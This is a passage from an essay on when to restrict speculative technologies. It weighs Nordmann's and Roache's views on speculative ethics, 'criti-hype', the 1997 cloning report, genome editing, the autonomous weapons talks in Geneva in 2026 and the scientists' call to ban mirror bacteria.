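Nordmann accepted the first step. The second is a very weak claim, since "might one day" covers any probability above zero and any date. The third needs two further premises, that the research would succeed in time to save particular people and that the critic's doubts would delay it. It also changes the offence from withholding an existing treatment to doubting one that does not exist. With the "if" restored, the argument shows only that the research has some chance of saving lives, which is a reason to compare it with other research. Nordmann composed this extreme version himself, although he quoted the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who saw no difference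 between preventing a death through medicine and "preventing death through defeating ageing".

He directed his criticism "with equal force" at opponents of enhancement who write long arguments for rejecting such technologies, because they accept a burden of proof that belongs to the promoters. In his view, someone who rejects an imagined future with moral outrage still helps to make it believable.

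### Three objections

Nordmann's first objection was that these debates rest on credulity. He quoted the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, they might match the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

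That date depends heavily on what "similar" means. The speed had risen twentyfold in four years, but two measurements are not enough to tell whether it would keep multiplying at that pace or keep adding 38 bits a minute every four years. In the first case, it would have reached ordinary speech, roughly 7,200 bits a minute at eight bits a letter, in about 2013. In the second, patients in 2020 would have been spelling about 22 letters a minute.

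The forecast was too early but not absurd. In 2023, teams at Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco, reported implants that let paralysed patients communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, somewhat under half the speed of conversation. The implants detect patients' attempts to speak rather than reading their thoughts, a distinction Nordmann had insisted on.

Another of Nordmann's examples has held up less well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that nobody could safely rule out human-level artificial intelligence by 2050, and that people should therefore consider the possibility. Nordmann called the prospect "incredible" and compared the reasoning to the claim that schools should teach creationism because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. He was right that not knowing whether something will happen is no evidence that it will. But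 machines now prove open mathematical conjectures, with more than 20 years of Bostrom's period left, so Nordmann's sense of what was credible would have been a poor guide to what deserved attention.

He did accept some warnings about the future. He wrote that the public and politicians had taken care to establish that global warming was real, or at least highly plausible, before discussing what to do about it. Schick (2014), in *Lessons for the Future?*, adds that climate scenarios come from models that scientists build and test independently of the ethical debate, whereas writers on enhancement use little rigorous method to project theirs. An advocate of restriction can therefore test a forecast by checking whether it has support from anyone who is neither selling the technology nor campaigning against it.

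The second objection was that ethical concern is "a scarce and valuable resource", which people should not squander on incredible futures. Nordmann argued that while ethicists discussed machines that might read minds, they were neglecting deep-brain stimulation, which treats tremor or severe depression through implanted electrodes and can alter a patient's mood. Nordmann and Rip (2009) repeated the complaint in *Mind the gap revisited*. Six years after a call for more ethical work on nanotechnology, the field had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. They judged most of this work too futuristic but gave no figure, so readers had to rely largely on their word.

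Nordmann's third objection was that the questions are unintelligible. People can picture themselves playing the piano better, he wrote, but they have no standpoint for judging an improved human species. He asked whether a crowd of Gandhis and Martin Luther Kings would start beating each other up. People can make enhancement seem intelligible only by treating a human being as a machine with separate settings for strength, memory and lifespan.

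This objection may have merit where enhancement is concerned, but it has little force against most warnings of catastrophe, because people can understand what a hydrogen bomb or a runaway replicator would do without imagining a new kind of human being. The objection applies better to McKibben's worry about what would happen to human meaning if machines did all the work.

### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann and other critics of speculation in 2008. She accepted that ethicists have to choose what to work on, but called speculation "a red herring". She argued that they should choose whatever does most to promote what is valuable, whether the issue is current, likely or remote. In her view, a rule against speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important projects in ethics.

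She relied on ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, by which it is worth preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. She used this against the philosophers John Weckert and James Moor, who had proposed a precautionary principle that considered only "credible" threats. Their version would ignore some risks that a cost-benefit analysis would count, even though people usually defend precaution as the more cautious approach.

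Roache also noted that people's judgements of how likely a scenario is depend partly on whether they want it to happen and whether it seems familiar and controllable. If so, a rule that admits only plausible scenarios will tend to exclude unfamiliar ones. She thought Nordmann's other objections did not make a compelling case by themselves and that the problem of unintelligibility arguably did not exist, though she did not have room to explain why.

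A low probability is therefore not enough to dismiss a warning. Expert assurances are not enough either, because the experts may be wrong. Suppose a chemist's argument puts the chance of a dangerous assembler at one in a billion, but one in a hundred such arguments contains a serious error. If the chance of a dangerous assembler is one in a hundred when the argument is wrong, the overall chance is about one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

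Whether a one-in-10,000 chance of a working assembler justifies a restriction depends on the restriction's cost. If a working assembler would cause an expected harm of 100,000, a ban with a fixed cost of 20 is justified only when the chance is above about one in 5,000, so one in 10,000 is too low. For a narrower ban with a fixed cost of 2, the threshold is about one in 50,000, so one in 10,000 is high enough.

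But the same arithmetic will support almost any disaster anyone can describe. An opponent could say that banning assemblers has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaving humanity defenceless against some future plague, and that calculation would look just as impressive. The underlying difficulty, identified in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025), is that risk usually means probability multiplied by impact, and the probability is unknown for many emerging technologies. A remote possibility can deserve attention when the potential harm is great, but that does not meet Nordmann's demand for a reason to take this possibility more seriously than its rivals.

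Nordmann and Rip, who cite Roache, answered that the argument from disruptive but remote scenarios leaves out the fact that time spent on one question is lost to another. This is a fair point, but in making it they accept Roache's standard. The two sides then disagree about how much good the attention would do, which depends on more than the size of the danger.

Suppose a remote danger has an expected harm of 1,000 and a present one has an expected harm of 100. If a year's work would cut the remote harm by 0.001 per cent or the present harm by 5 per cent, it would prevent 0.01 units of remote harm or 5 of present harm, so the present danger should come first. If the same work would cut the remote harm by 1 per cent, it would prevent 10 units, and the remote danger should come first. A remote danger therefore most deserves attention when something useful can be done about it now.

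It is also unclear how much public concerns compete for attention. An ethicist who writes one paper has less time for another, but a public alarmed by one danger may become more interested in others. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar calls the claim that attention is a fixed sum "wrong on every level" and says that whether two causes compete is an empirical question. Researchers have begun to study that question with survey experiments. The history of nanotechnology gives Lazar some support, since the 2003 law that followed the alarm about gray goo also funded studies of more ordinary risks.

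### Three claims inside one promise

Nordmann and Rip proposed that ethicists begin with "reality checks" on what promoters predict. Lucivero and colleagues agreed that ethicists should not take predictions on trust, but thought reality checks were too simple a remedy, because nobody can yet check a prediction against reality. They suggested asking why a particular audience finds the prediction plausible, and dividing it into claims about feasibility, usability and desirability.

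One of their examples is a handheld blood test that Philips and bioMérieux planned for hospital emergency departments. The companies said it would help doctors diagnose heart attacks sooner. The case for the device depends on three claims. The first is that it will detect the right substances quickly and accurately. The second is that busy staff will use it properly and act on the result. The third is that faster testing meets a real need and will improve patients' health. The first claim could be true even if either of the others is false.

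Claims about feasibility and desirability need different kinds of scrutiny. On feasibility, they advised relying on scientific journals and laboratories, where researchers have to convince their peers, rather than on press releases. On desirability, they thought people usually showed too little imagination. Promoters and critics tend to assume that people will judge a future technology by today's values, although the technology may change those values.

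This division lets an advocate of restriction do more than accept or reject a promoter's whole story. McKibben, for example, could have said that assemblers were physically possible, that nobody knew whether engineers could build them, and that a world run by them would be undesirable even if they worked perfectly. Each statement can be right or wrong without affecting the others. A campaign loses these distinctions if it accepts everything the promoter predicts and disputes only whether the result would be good.

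Nordmann later argued that responsible innovation does not need anticipation at all, partly because talk about the future gives people an illusion of controlling it. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, replies that Nordmann treated anticipation as prediction. People also use imagined futures to explore alternatives and to examine the assumptions behind a promise, and Nordmann himself approved of similar exercises under other names. He accepted thought experiments because philosophers can learn from imagining something, such as an evil demon, without believing it exists.

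A writer can therefore grant that a technology is feasible just for the sake of argument. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, give the example of artificial wombs. To expose coercion in maternity care today, some writers have imagined how authorities might use an artificial womb to coerce pregnant women, while acknowledging that no such device can yet replace pregnancy. Their conclusion about present care does not depend on anyone building the device, though a proposal to ban artificial wombs would depend on that much more heavily.

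### Criti-hype

Even a careful concession that a technology can be built might help its promoters. Nordmann and Rip observed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical discussion of it. Their explanation was that philosophers who discuss a technology's ethics "lend further credibility to its power and promise".

In a 2021 online essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel gave the name "criti-hype" to criticism that accepts a promoter's inflated claims of enormous change but warns of dangers where the promoter promised benefits. The historian David Brock had earlier called such dangers "wishful worries", which he defined as "problems that it would be nice to have" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026).

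Vinsel's best-known examples concern social media. The 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma* portrays a company's algorithm as a team of men at a control desk, steering a teenager's behaviour. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* that companies such as Google and Facebook use personal data to predict and shape what people do. Vinsel objected that these critics had accepted the companies' claims about their own power without good evidence. The companies have a reason to exaggerate that power, because they sell advertising by claiming that it influences people.

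Lazar, who defends speculation about future technology, agrees with this criticism of Zuboff. He writes that she gave too much credence to people selling advertisements and too little to research showing that closely targeted advertising has modest effects, if any. Even a modest effect could decide a close election. An advertisement that changed one vote in 500 would change 10,000 votes among five million voters. But this is a much weaker claim than the claim that companies control people's minds.

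The overstatement also bases the case for restriction on the wrong danger. If the main harm were that companies could control behaviour, evidence that their advertisements barely work would weaken the case for regulating them. But a company can leak the intimate data it collects even if its advertisements don't work, and businesses that believe the sales pitch waste their money.

The word "criti-hype" can blur two accusations. One is that the critic's concession is false, as Lazar thinks Zuboff's was. The other is that the concession helps promoters, which could happen even if it is true. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee correctly said that the hydrogen bomb would probably work, but it feared that demonstrating this would encourage other governments to build one. The two accusations need separate evidence, because a concession can also be false without helping promoters.

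The distinction matters because opponents can use the second accusation to avoid arguing about the first. Bareis and colleagues have applied Nordmann's criticism to 81 academic papers on existential risk from artificial intelligence, and other critics of the industry use Vinsel's term for the same purpose. But nobody can determine whether those papers overstate what machines will do by asking who benefits from the warning.

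### Does criticism actually help promoters?

Lazar thinks it implausible that conditional statements contribute to hype. A writer who describes what would follow if a machine had certain abilities has not said that it will have them. That is logically true, but Nordmann's complaint was that people drop the "if" as the discussion proceeds. Margaret Atwood's confidence in nanotechnology after reading *Enough* may be an example, though a weak one, since the book argued that the technology was coming.

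Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read a company's claim about its product alone, with a warning that accepts the claim, or with a criticism that doubts it, and then asking them how likely the product is to work. If the people who read the warning gave higher estimates than those who read the claim alone, the warning would have increased belief in the product.

An effect on investment would be harder to establish. An impressive demonstration tends to attract both money and alarm, so the two could rise together even if neither influenced the other. Better evidence would come from something that changed the amount of criticism but not the technology, such as a documentary released a year earlier in one country than in another. Investors' records might also help if they showed people citing a critic's warning as a reason to buy. Nordmann and Rip offered no evidence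 of this kind, and Vinsel's examples show that critics repeated promoters' claims, but not that anyone invested as a result.

The history of nanotechnology offers evidence on both sides. The same visions that frightened Joy excited some of the legislators who funded the field in 2003. But the industry lobbied against a study of assemblers, which would be odd if it had regarded the warnings as useful publicity. Nordmann and Rip also feared that worries about the most futuristic visions could "cast a shadow" on all ongoing work in the field. If they were right, speculative warnings can damage a technology's reputation as well as improve it.

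An advocate of restriction would also need to know a warning's net effect. Suppose restriction is worthwhile only if the technology has at least a one-in-three chance of working, and a warning raises the public's estimate from 20 per cent to 40 per cent. The warning has made the technology more believable and given the public a reason to support the restriction. If the true chance is 40 per cent, the warning has corrected a mistake, and any extra investment is a harm to weigh against the better-informed support. If the true chance is 20 per cent, the advocate has won support for a restriction that is not worthwhile and may also have helped the promoter raise money.

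## Human cloning and autonomous weapons

Campaigners who distrust forecasts can instead object to a technology's current flaws. In 1997 an American commission advised against cloning a human being because the procedure was unsafe. Since about 2012, campaigners against autonomous weapons have said that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. These objections are contingent, meaning that they no longer apply if somebody fixes the technical shortcoming. Opponents of each technology also raised principled objections, which would apply even if it worked perfectly.

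### The cloning report of 1997

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. They had replaced the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with one from a cell of a ewe's udder. President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of 18 scientists and non-scientists, 90 days to report on the ethics.

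It was easy to argue that cloning a person would be unsafe. The Scottish team had transferred nuclei into 277 eggs and implanted 29 embryos to get one live lamb. *Recommendations of the Commission*, a chapter of the panel's June 1997 report, called it morally unacceptable "at this time" for anyone to try to create a child this way. The panel's members agreed on this because the technique was not safe.

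They did not agree on anything else. Some people feared that a cloned child would have a weaker sense of individuality, or that cloning would encourage eugenics and lead people to treat others as objects. Others valued reproductive choice and freedom of inquiry. The Commission wrote that "time is an ally" and left open whether the country should eventually allow cloning or ban it permanently.

It therefore asked Congress for a ban that would expire after three to five years unless renewed. Before then, an oversight body would report on the state of the science and the ethical questions.

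The focus on safety was apparently deliberate. Baptist Press, citing The Washington Post, reported that the Commission had aimed for "the common ground of safety concerns". Arguing from safety also had the advantage of not requiring the Commission to reject the other side's premises. The Commission noted that the risk to the child might justify a ban even if people had a fundamental right to try to reproduce by cloning. On 9 June, in his *Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation* (1997), Clinton thanked the Commission and proposed a ban.

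### Kass's objection

Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist at the University of Chicago, thought the Commission had conceded the argument. Kass (1998) wrote in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* that the Commission had offered "not one agreed-upon reason to object" to cloning once it became feasible with little risk to the child. Its members said that the other ethical issues needed discussion before anyone used the technology, but Kass pointed out that they had not said the discussion should decide whether anyone used it.

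Kass also noticed that a ban based on safety gives researchers a reason to make the procedure safe. The Commission wanted Congress to review the ban as the technique improved, and he asked how it could improve unless somebody experimented on cloned human embryos.

Kass's own objection was that a cloned child receives a set of genes that someone has already lived with, chosen by parents who expect the earlier life to guide the new one. He called this "inherently despotic", even when the parents are kind. This objection would still apply if cloning succeeded every time.

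People on the left also complained. Pat Mooney of RAFI, an activist group now called ETC Group, said that the Commission had "sidestepped all the tough ethical issues" and signalled to the biotechnology industry that it could move ahead.

Principled objections can also lose force as people get used to a technology. Kass relied heavily on the repugnance most people felt at the idea of cloning, and he admitted that many could not explain it. He also complained that Americans had grown used to test-tube babies and surrogate pregnancy, and that opinions nearly everyone had held 25 years earlier now required an apology. If he was right, familiarity could weaken the objection to cloning even if the technique did not improve.

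### Why Congress passed no ban

In January 2002, near the end of the five years the Commission had suggested, the National Academy of Sciences reviewed cloning again. The President's Council on Bioethics noted in *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) that the Academy had also called cloning unethical "at this time" because of likely physical harm. A five-year ban passed in 1997 would therefore have come up for renewal while the reason for it still held.

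President George W. Bush had created the Council and made Kass its chairman. Its members unanimously opposed cloning to produce children, and their report objected on principle as well as on safety grounds. So a principled argument can win agreement, at least on a panel chosen by a sympathetic president.

Congress was harder to persuade. Almost no legislators defended cloning babies, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. The House of Representatives voted in July 2001 to ban both. In CBHD's *To Clone or Not to Clone*, the Council's executive director explained that one significant minority of senators wanted to allow the research and another opposed any bill that permitted it. Because legislators had linked the two issues, neither side could pass a law.

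Kass argued that anyone who opposed cloned babies should also oppose making cloned embryos, since nobody could control where the embryos went. This worry about enforcement was reasonable, but demanding a ban on both helped prevent a ban on cloning babies alone, which nearly everyone wanted. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a person, although many other countries do.

The safety objection has lasted much longer than Kass feared it would. In 2018 a team in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. The team implanted 79 embryos, and two resulted in surviving births. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being.

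### Heritable genome editing

The debate over heritable genome editing has followed the same pattern. This kind of editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the resulting person can pass the change to their children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned him, mostly because the editing was unsafe and the girls had no medical need for it.

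In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including two pioneers of the CRISPR editing method, called in *Nature* for a moratorium of perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and had broad consensus among its people. This proposal improved on the Commission's because solving the safety problem would not have been enough to end the restraint.

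In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two other organisations in the field called for a ten-year moratorium, chiefly because of unresolved safety problems. Within months, investors were funding companies that hoped to solve them. A San Francisco start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether editing embryos could be safe, and another company, Manhattan Genomics, said it wanted to correct mutations that cause disease. Opponents who object on safety grounds tell such a company which problems to work on, and if it solves them, it will have answered the objection.

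Someone who opposes cloning on principle would need new arguments against gene editing. Kass did not object in principle to gene therapy on an embryo, because it would heal an existing individual, and he considered even editing eggs and sperm less radical than cloning. He worried that people would stop distinguishing between treating disease and designing better children.

American law shows that a temporary restriction can last. A clause in annual spending laws stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of heritable editing. The clause expires each year, but Congress has repeatedly renewed it since 2015.

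### Can a machine recognise a civilian?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks its targets without human intervention. Under the principle of distinction, the laws of war allow soldiers to attack other soldiers but not to deliberately attack civilians, and they forbid weapons that strike both indiscriminately. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the new Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called this principle arguably the bedrock of those laws and said that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with it.

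The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer explain in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the law does not define a civilian precisely enough for a programmer to write the definition into software, and that recognising one depends on the situation. A man carrying a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding his goats or a soldier trying to surrender. Rosert and Sauer agree with campaigners that no existing or foreseeable computer understands enough about people to tell which he is.

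The difficulty is less serious for some targets. The Israeli weapon Harpy, which the same paper cites as an autonomous weapon already in use, circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Harpy does not need to recognise people to find a radar, but it cannot identify anyone standing beside one.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave the best-known reply to the campaigners. He thought machines might eventually judge better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire while a target is uncertain. It does not panic or take revenge, and it can quickly combine information from many sensors. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians, and fewer than half agreed that all civilians deserved dignity and respect.

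In 2013 Arkin supported a moratorium on using autonomous weapons until they met the required standard, but opposed a permanent ban because they might save civilian lives. The Commission had treated cloning in much the same way. Anyone who objects only that machines make too many mistakes should accept Arkin's position, and should want the machines once they make fewer mistakes than people.

### The objection from dignity

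Some opponents would reject autonomous weapons even if they could comply with the law. In a 2013 report quoted in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, questioned whether programmers could make the weapons comply. He added that their use might be unacceptable anyway because "robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings".

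Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to lead with this second argument. They wrote that a machine that decides to kill someone reduces that person to a data point and treats them as an object. They preferred this argument mainly because it would still hold as the technology improved, and opponents of a ban were already citing technical progress. It also covered soldiers, whereas the argument from distinction implied that machines could kill soldiers freely as long as they spared civilians. They feared that a campaign about civilians might lead only to limits on where militaries could use the weapons, such as a rule that still allowed them on the high seas.

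They also answered the objection that a dead person is equally dead whoever made the decision. They replied first that a death nobody intended is arbitrary and meaningless for the victim, and second that a society that no longer has to take responsibility for killing may lose touch with basic humanitarian norms. The second reply is a prediction about how societies behave, so evidence could refute it. Artillery is a problem for the first reply, because it often kills people whom nobody chose individually. Defenders can say that somebody still decided to fire the gun, but the same is true of launching an autonomous weapon. They therefore have to specify how closely a person must control each attack.

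### Lasers, landmines and cluster bombs

*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compares the campaign with two that had succeeded, examining how campaigners described each weapon, whom they mobilised and where governments negotiated.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main objection | Blinding soldiers for life is cruel | Mines maim civilians | Machines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers |
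| Evidence of harm | Few cases, but everyone can imagine blindness | Hospital data and photographs of victims | No typical injury and no famous image |
| Governments | The United States went from opposing a ban to leading support for one | Canada led; China, India and Russia stayed away | 30 supported a ban in 2020, with no clear leader |
| Outcome | Ban in 1995 | Ban in 1997 | No treaty by December 2026 |

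Blinding lasers are the best precedent for banning a weapon because of what it does when it works. Opponents called the lasers cruel because they blinded people, and improving the lasers would have strengthened that objection. In the 1970s, diplomats treated the lasers as a weapon of the future and paid them little attention. The Red Cross later held four meetings of experts on their technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects, and governments banned them before armies had used them widely.

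The campaign against landmines objected to a fault that engineers could partly fix. In the mid-1990s, governments meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, distinguished "dumb" mines from "smart" ones that disarm themselves. Campaigners rejected the distinction, pursued negotiations outside the convention and won a complete ban in 1997. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, instead exempts certain weapons that carry fewer than ten small bombs, if each bomb can aim at a single target and disable itself. An objection to a technical fault can thus lead to either a complete ban or one that exempts improved models.

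Rosert and Sauer concluded that campaigners had copied the earlier strategies too closely. A landmine is a kind of object, but autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon and switch on or off. The phrase "killer robots" attracted attention but also sounded like science fiction, which let opponents call the discussion premature. The authors recommended three changes:

- Campaigners should lead with human dignity.
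- They should ask governments to require meaningful human control over weapons, as well as or instead of banning a category of machine.
- They should press the members of the UN convention to decide by majority vote, which its text does not forbid.

### The case against leading with dignity

The evidence for the first recommendation is thin. Rosert and Sauer cited polls in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71 per cent of Germans opposed giving artificial intelligence control of weapons in war. These polls measured opposition but do not show which argument caused it. Their second paper cites better evidence from polls in many countries, in which opponents' main reason was that the weapons crossed a moral line. But in a survey experiment published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more favourable to the weapons when they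 read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, which suggests that some people's opposition depended on circumstances.

Governments also seem to have made little use of the dignity argument. In 2018 the UN convention's expert group agreed on ten possible guiding principles. Five were about law, and none mentioned dignity. Rosert and Sauer took this as a sign that campaigners had neglected the argument. Diplomats had been hearing it for five years, however, so the omission could equally mean that it had not persuaded enough of them. Under a consensus rule, a few objectors could have kept it out. Neither paper compares how many governments each argument won over. Rosert and Sauer conceded that dignity was not a crucial idea in that forum, which deals with the laws of war, and expected it to matter more elsewhere.

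Critics also complain that nobody agrees on what dignity means. Rosert and Sauer answered that "civilian" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague as well, and the laws of war depend on both. That answers the charge of vagueness well, but it doesn't address the possibility that refusing the machines could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill ten civilians in every 1,000 attacks and machines wrongly kill four. Someone who refuses the machines on principle has to accept six more civilian deaths per 1,000 attacks. Some people will accept that, as they accept other limits on how to fight, but campaigners for humane warfare would find it hard to explain.

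Objections other than dignity would also remain if the weapons were better engineered. If the machines are cheap and put no soldiers at risk, an army might make 5,000 attacks instead of 1,000. At four deaths per 1,000 attacks, it would kill 20 civilians, twice as many as the soldiers did. Rosert and Sauer mention warnings that autonomous weapons could start arms races and make war easier to begin. These dangers grow as the weapons improve. Events could disprove these predictions, but a government can accept them without taking a view on what dignity means.

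The authors acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Three cases cannot show how much each part of a strategy mattered. Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons differ in how much powerful armies want them, as well as in the arguments against them.

### Geneva, November 2026

By 2026, few people could dismiss autonomous weapons as science fiction. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, although armies have not deployed them widely. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. In September, Le Poidevin reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) that US and Russian objections had put agreement in doubt.

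The members of the UN convention met in Geneva that November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes that count as including states that are merely open to negotiating such an instrument.

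The conference decided by consensus, so every member had a veto. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from the campaigners' side. Under the draft at about two in the morning, governments would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. On 21 November the conference gave its expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to write a text. Governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

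The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting called this a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to start negotiating a treaty immediately.

JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia said existing law already covered the weapons. Neither objection depended on how well machines recognise civilians. The argument from distinction is a poor answer to Russia because it relies on the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks. A government can reply that the rule already forbids any autonomous weapons that break it, so no treaty is needed. Supporters of a treaty also had to argue that the laws of war were never designed for machines that choose targets. An argument from dignity is a case for a new rule, so it avoids this reply, but it gives a government that wants the weapons no obvious reason to agree.

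Campaigners have moved some way towards what Rosert and Sauer advised. Stop Killer Robots now lists "digital dehumanisation" among its main themes, and the Red Cross asks for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". But they have not left the forum. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each left it after one failed attempt. A treaty written elsewhere could pass without American or Russian consent, but it would not bind either country.

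### How long an objection lasts

Contingent objections are easier to agree on, because people with different values can all dislike a dangerous procedure or an inaccurate weapon. Such objections can lead to an early restriction, but someone may later fix the fault. Principled objections usually attract fewer people at first but last longer.

Which is better depends largely on how quickly engineers can fix the fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety argument has a 60 per cent chance of winning a five-year ban, and that each renewal has an 80 per cent chance while the fault remains. The average length of the ban, counting failure as zero, is

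0.6 × 5 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 15 years

A principled argument with a 20 per cent chance of winning a 40-year ban gives an average of only eight years of prohibition. But if engineers fix the fault during the first five years and Congress lets the ban lapse, the safety argument gives an average of three. Cloning has so far resembled the case in which the fault persists. Autonomous weapons may resemble the case in which engineers fix it, if machines keep getting better at interpreting what they see.

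While a contingent objection still holds, advocates can try to win agreement on a principled one, as the Commission hoped. This is harder if they have spent years saying that safety was the only problem, because a new objection that appears just as the old one fails looks like an excuse. Oppenheimer met similar suspicion when he opposed the hydrogen bomb first on moral grounds and then on technical ones. Heyns avoided the problem in 2013 by raising both objections at once and making clear that the principled one did not depend on the other.

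## Mirror bacteria and the cost of drawing attention

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked the world not to create mirror bacteria. Nobody could make them yet, and the scientists thought nobody would be able to for at least ten years. Opponents of cloning and autonomous weapons, by contrast, objected to techniques that engineers were already improving.

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses just one. The amino acids that make up proteins are left-handed, and DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and the molecules would all have to be reversed at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

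On its own, such a bacterium would live much like an ordinary one. But other living things recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and may not recognise reversed ones. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might therefore fail to respond to a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might fail to attack it. It would need no special ability to attack its victims. James Smith, one of the 38, told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, that "all a mirror bacterium needs to be able to do is grow".

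### From funding proposal to warning

Some of the people who signed the warning had wanted to build the organism. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," the biologist John Glass told Ornes (2026) in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The participants, none of whom was an immunologist, hoped that mirror microbes would make drugs that did not provoke the immune system.

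At about the same time, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risks, began funding Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biological threats, including mirror bacteria. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping he had missed something. Relman could not reassure him and consulted other specialists, who found no flaw in his reasoning either. A group formed around them and tried to disprove the danger. It later included Glass and Kate Adamala, who had shared a 2019 grant to explore the technology. Glass said that the longer he went through the arguments, "the more I started feeling ill".

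This history makes the warning more credible than most, because several signatories were giving up a project they had wanted to pursue. It is weaker evidence of how large the danger is, because the group grew by adding people the argument had persuaded. Their agreement does not show what a randomly chosen panel of experts would have concluded.

### What the scientists asked for

In 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a short article in *Science* that accompanied a 299-page technical report. They wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections from mirror bacteria in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and said most of them had started out sceptical.

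They recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and said funders should refuse to pay for it. They also wanted to ban the making of certain essential parts, such as a complete set of mirror genes. They asked for no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, for use in drugs, and said that much of the research on building ordinary cells should continue. Their recommendation would lapse if "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous.

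They did not think safety features would be enough. Scientists might design a mirror bacterium that could survive only in a laboratory, but someone could later remove the safeguard, and other groups could copy the method. The General Advisory Committee had wanted to avoid a demonstration of the hydrogen bomb for a similar reason.

They had to concede that mirror bacteria could be built, because there would be nothing to ban if the organism were physically impossible or engineers would never manage to make one. It also helped that two of the signatories, in Think Global Health, put it 10 to 30 years away. If a laboratory could have built one within a year, governments would have had little time to write rules, and the warning would have told reckless people about something they could do immediately.

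Mirror life was also easier to restrict because it was still far off. Michael Kay, a signatory whose laboratory develops mirror drugs, told the University of Utah that scientists could settle the limits "before anyone's livelihood depends on this". McKibben had said much the same about molecular assemblers. Smith reported estimates that creating mirror life would cost $500 million to $1 billion, a sum that few groups could raise if the main funders refused.

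The signatories also thought that a ban would sacrifice little, since chemists could make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. In the terms of the inequality at the start, both the benefit forgone and the fixed cost were small. There is some dispute about the benefit. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) agrees that better chemistry could meet the need for drugs. But a British government roundtable in January 2025, which included two of the signatories, noted that chemists could not yet make some promising mirror molecules in quantity. The notes of that meeting, the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), call large-scale production a key motivation for developing mirror organisms.

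### "Beyond the reach of present-day science"

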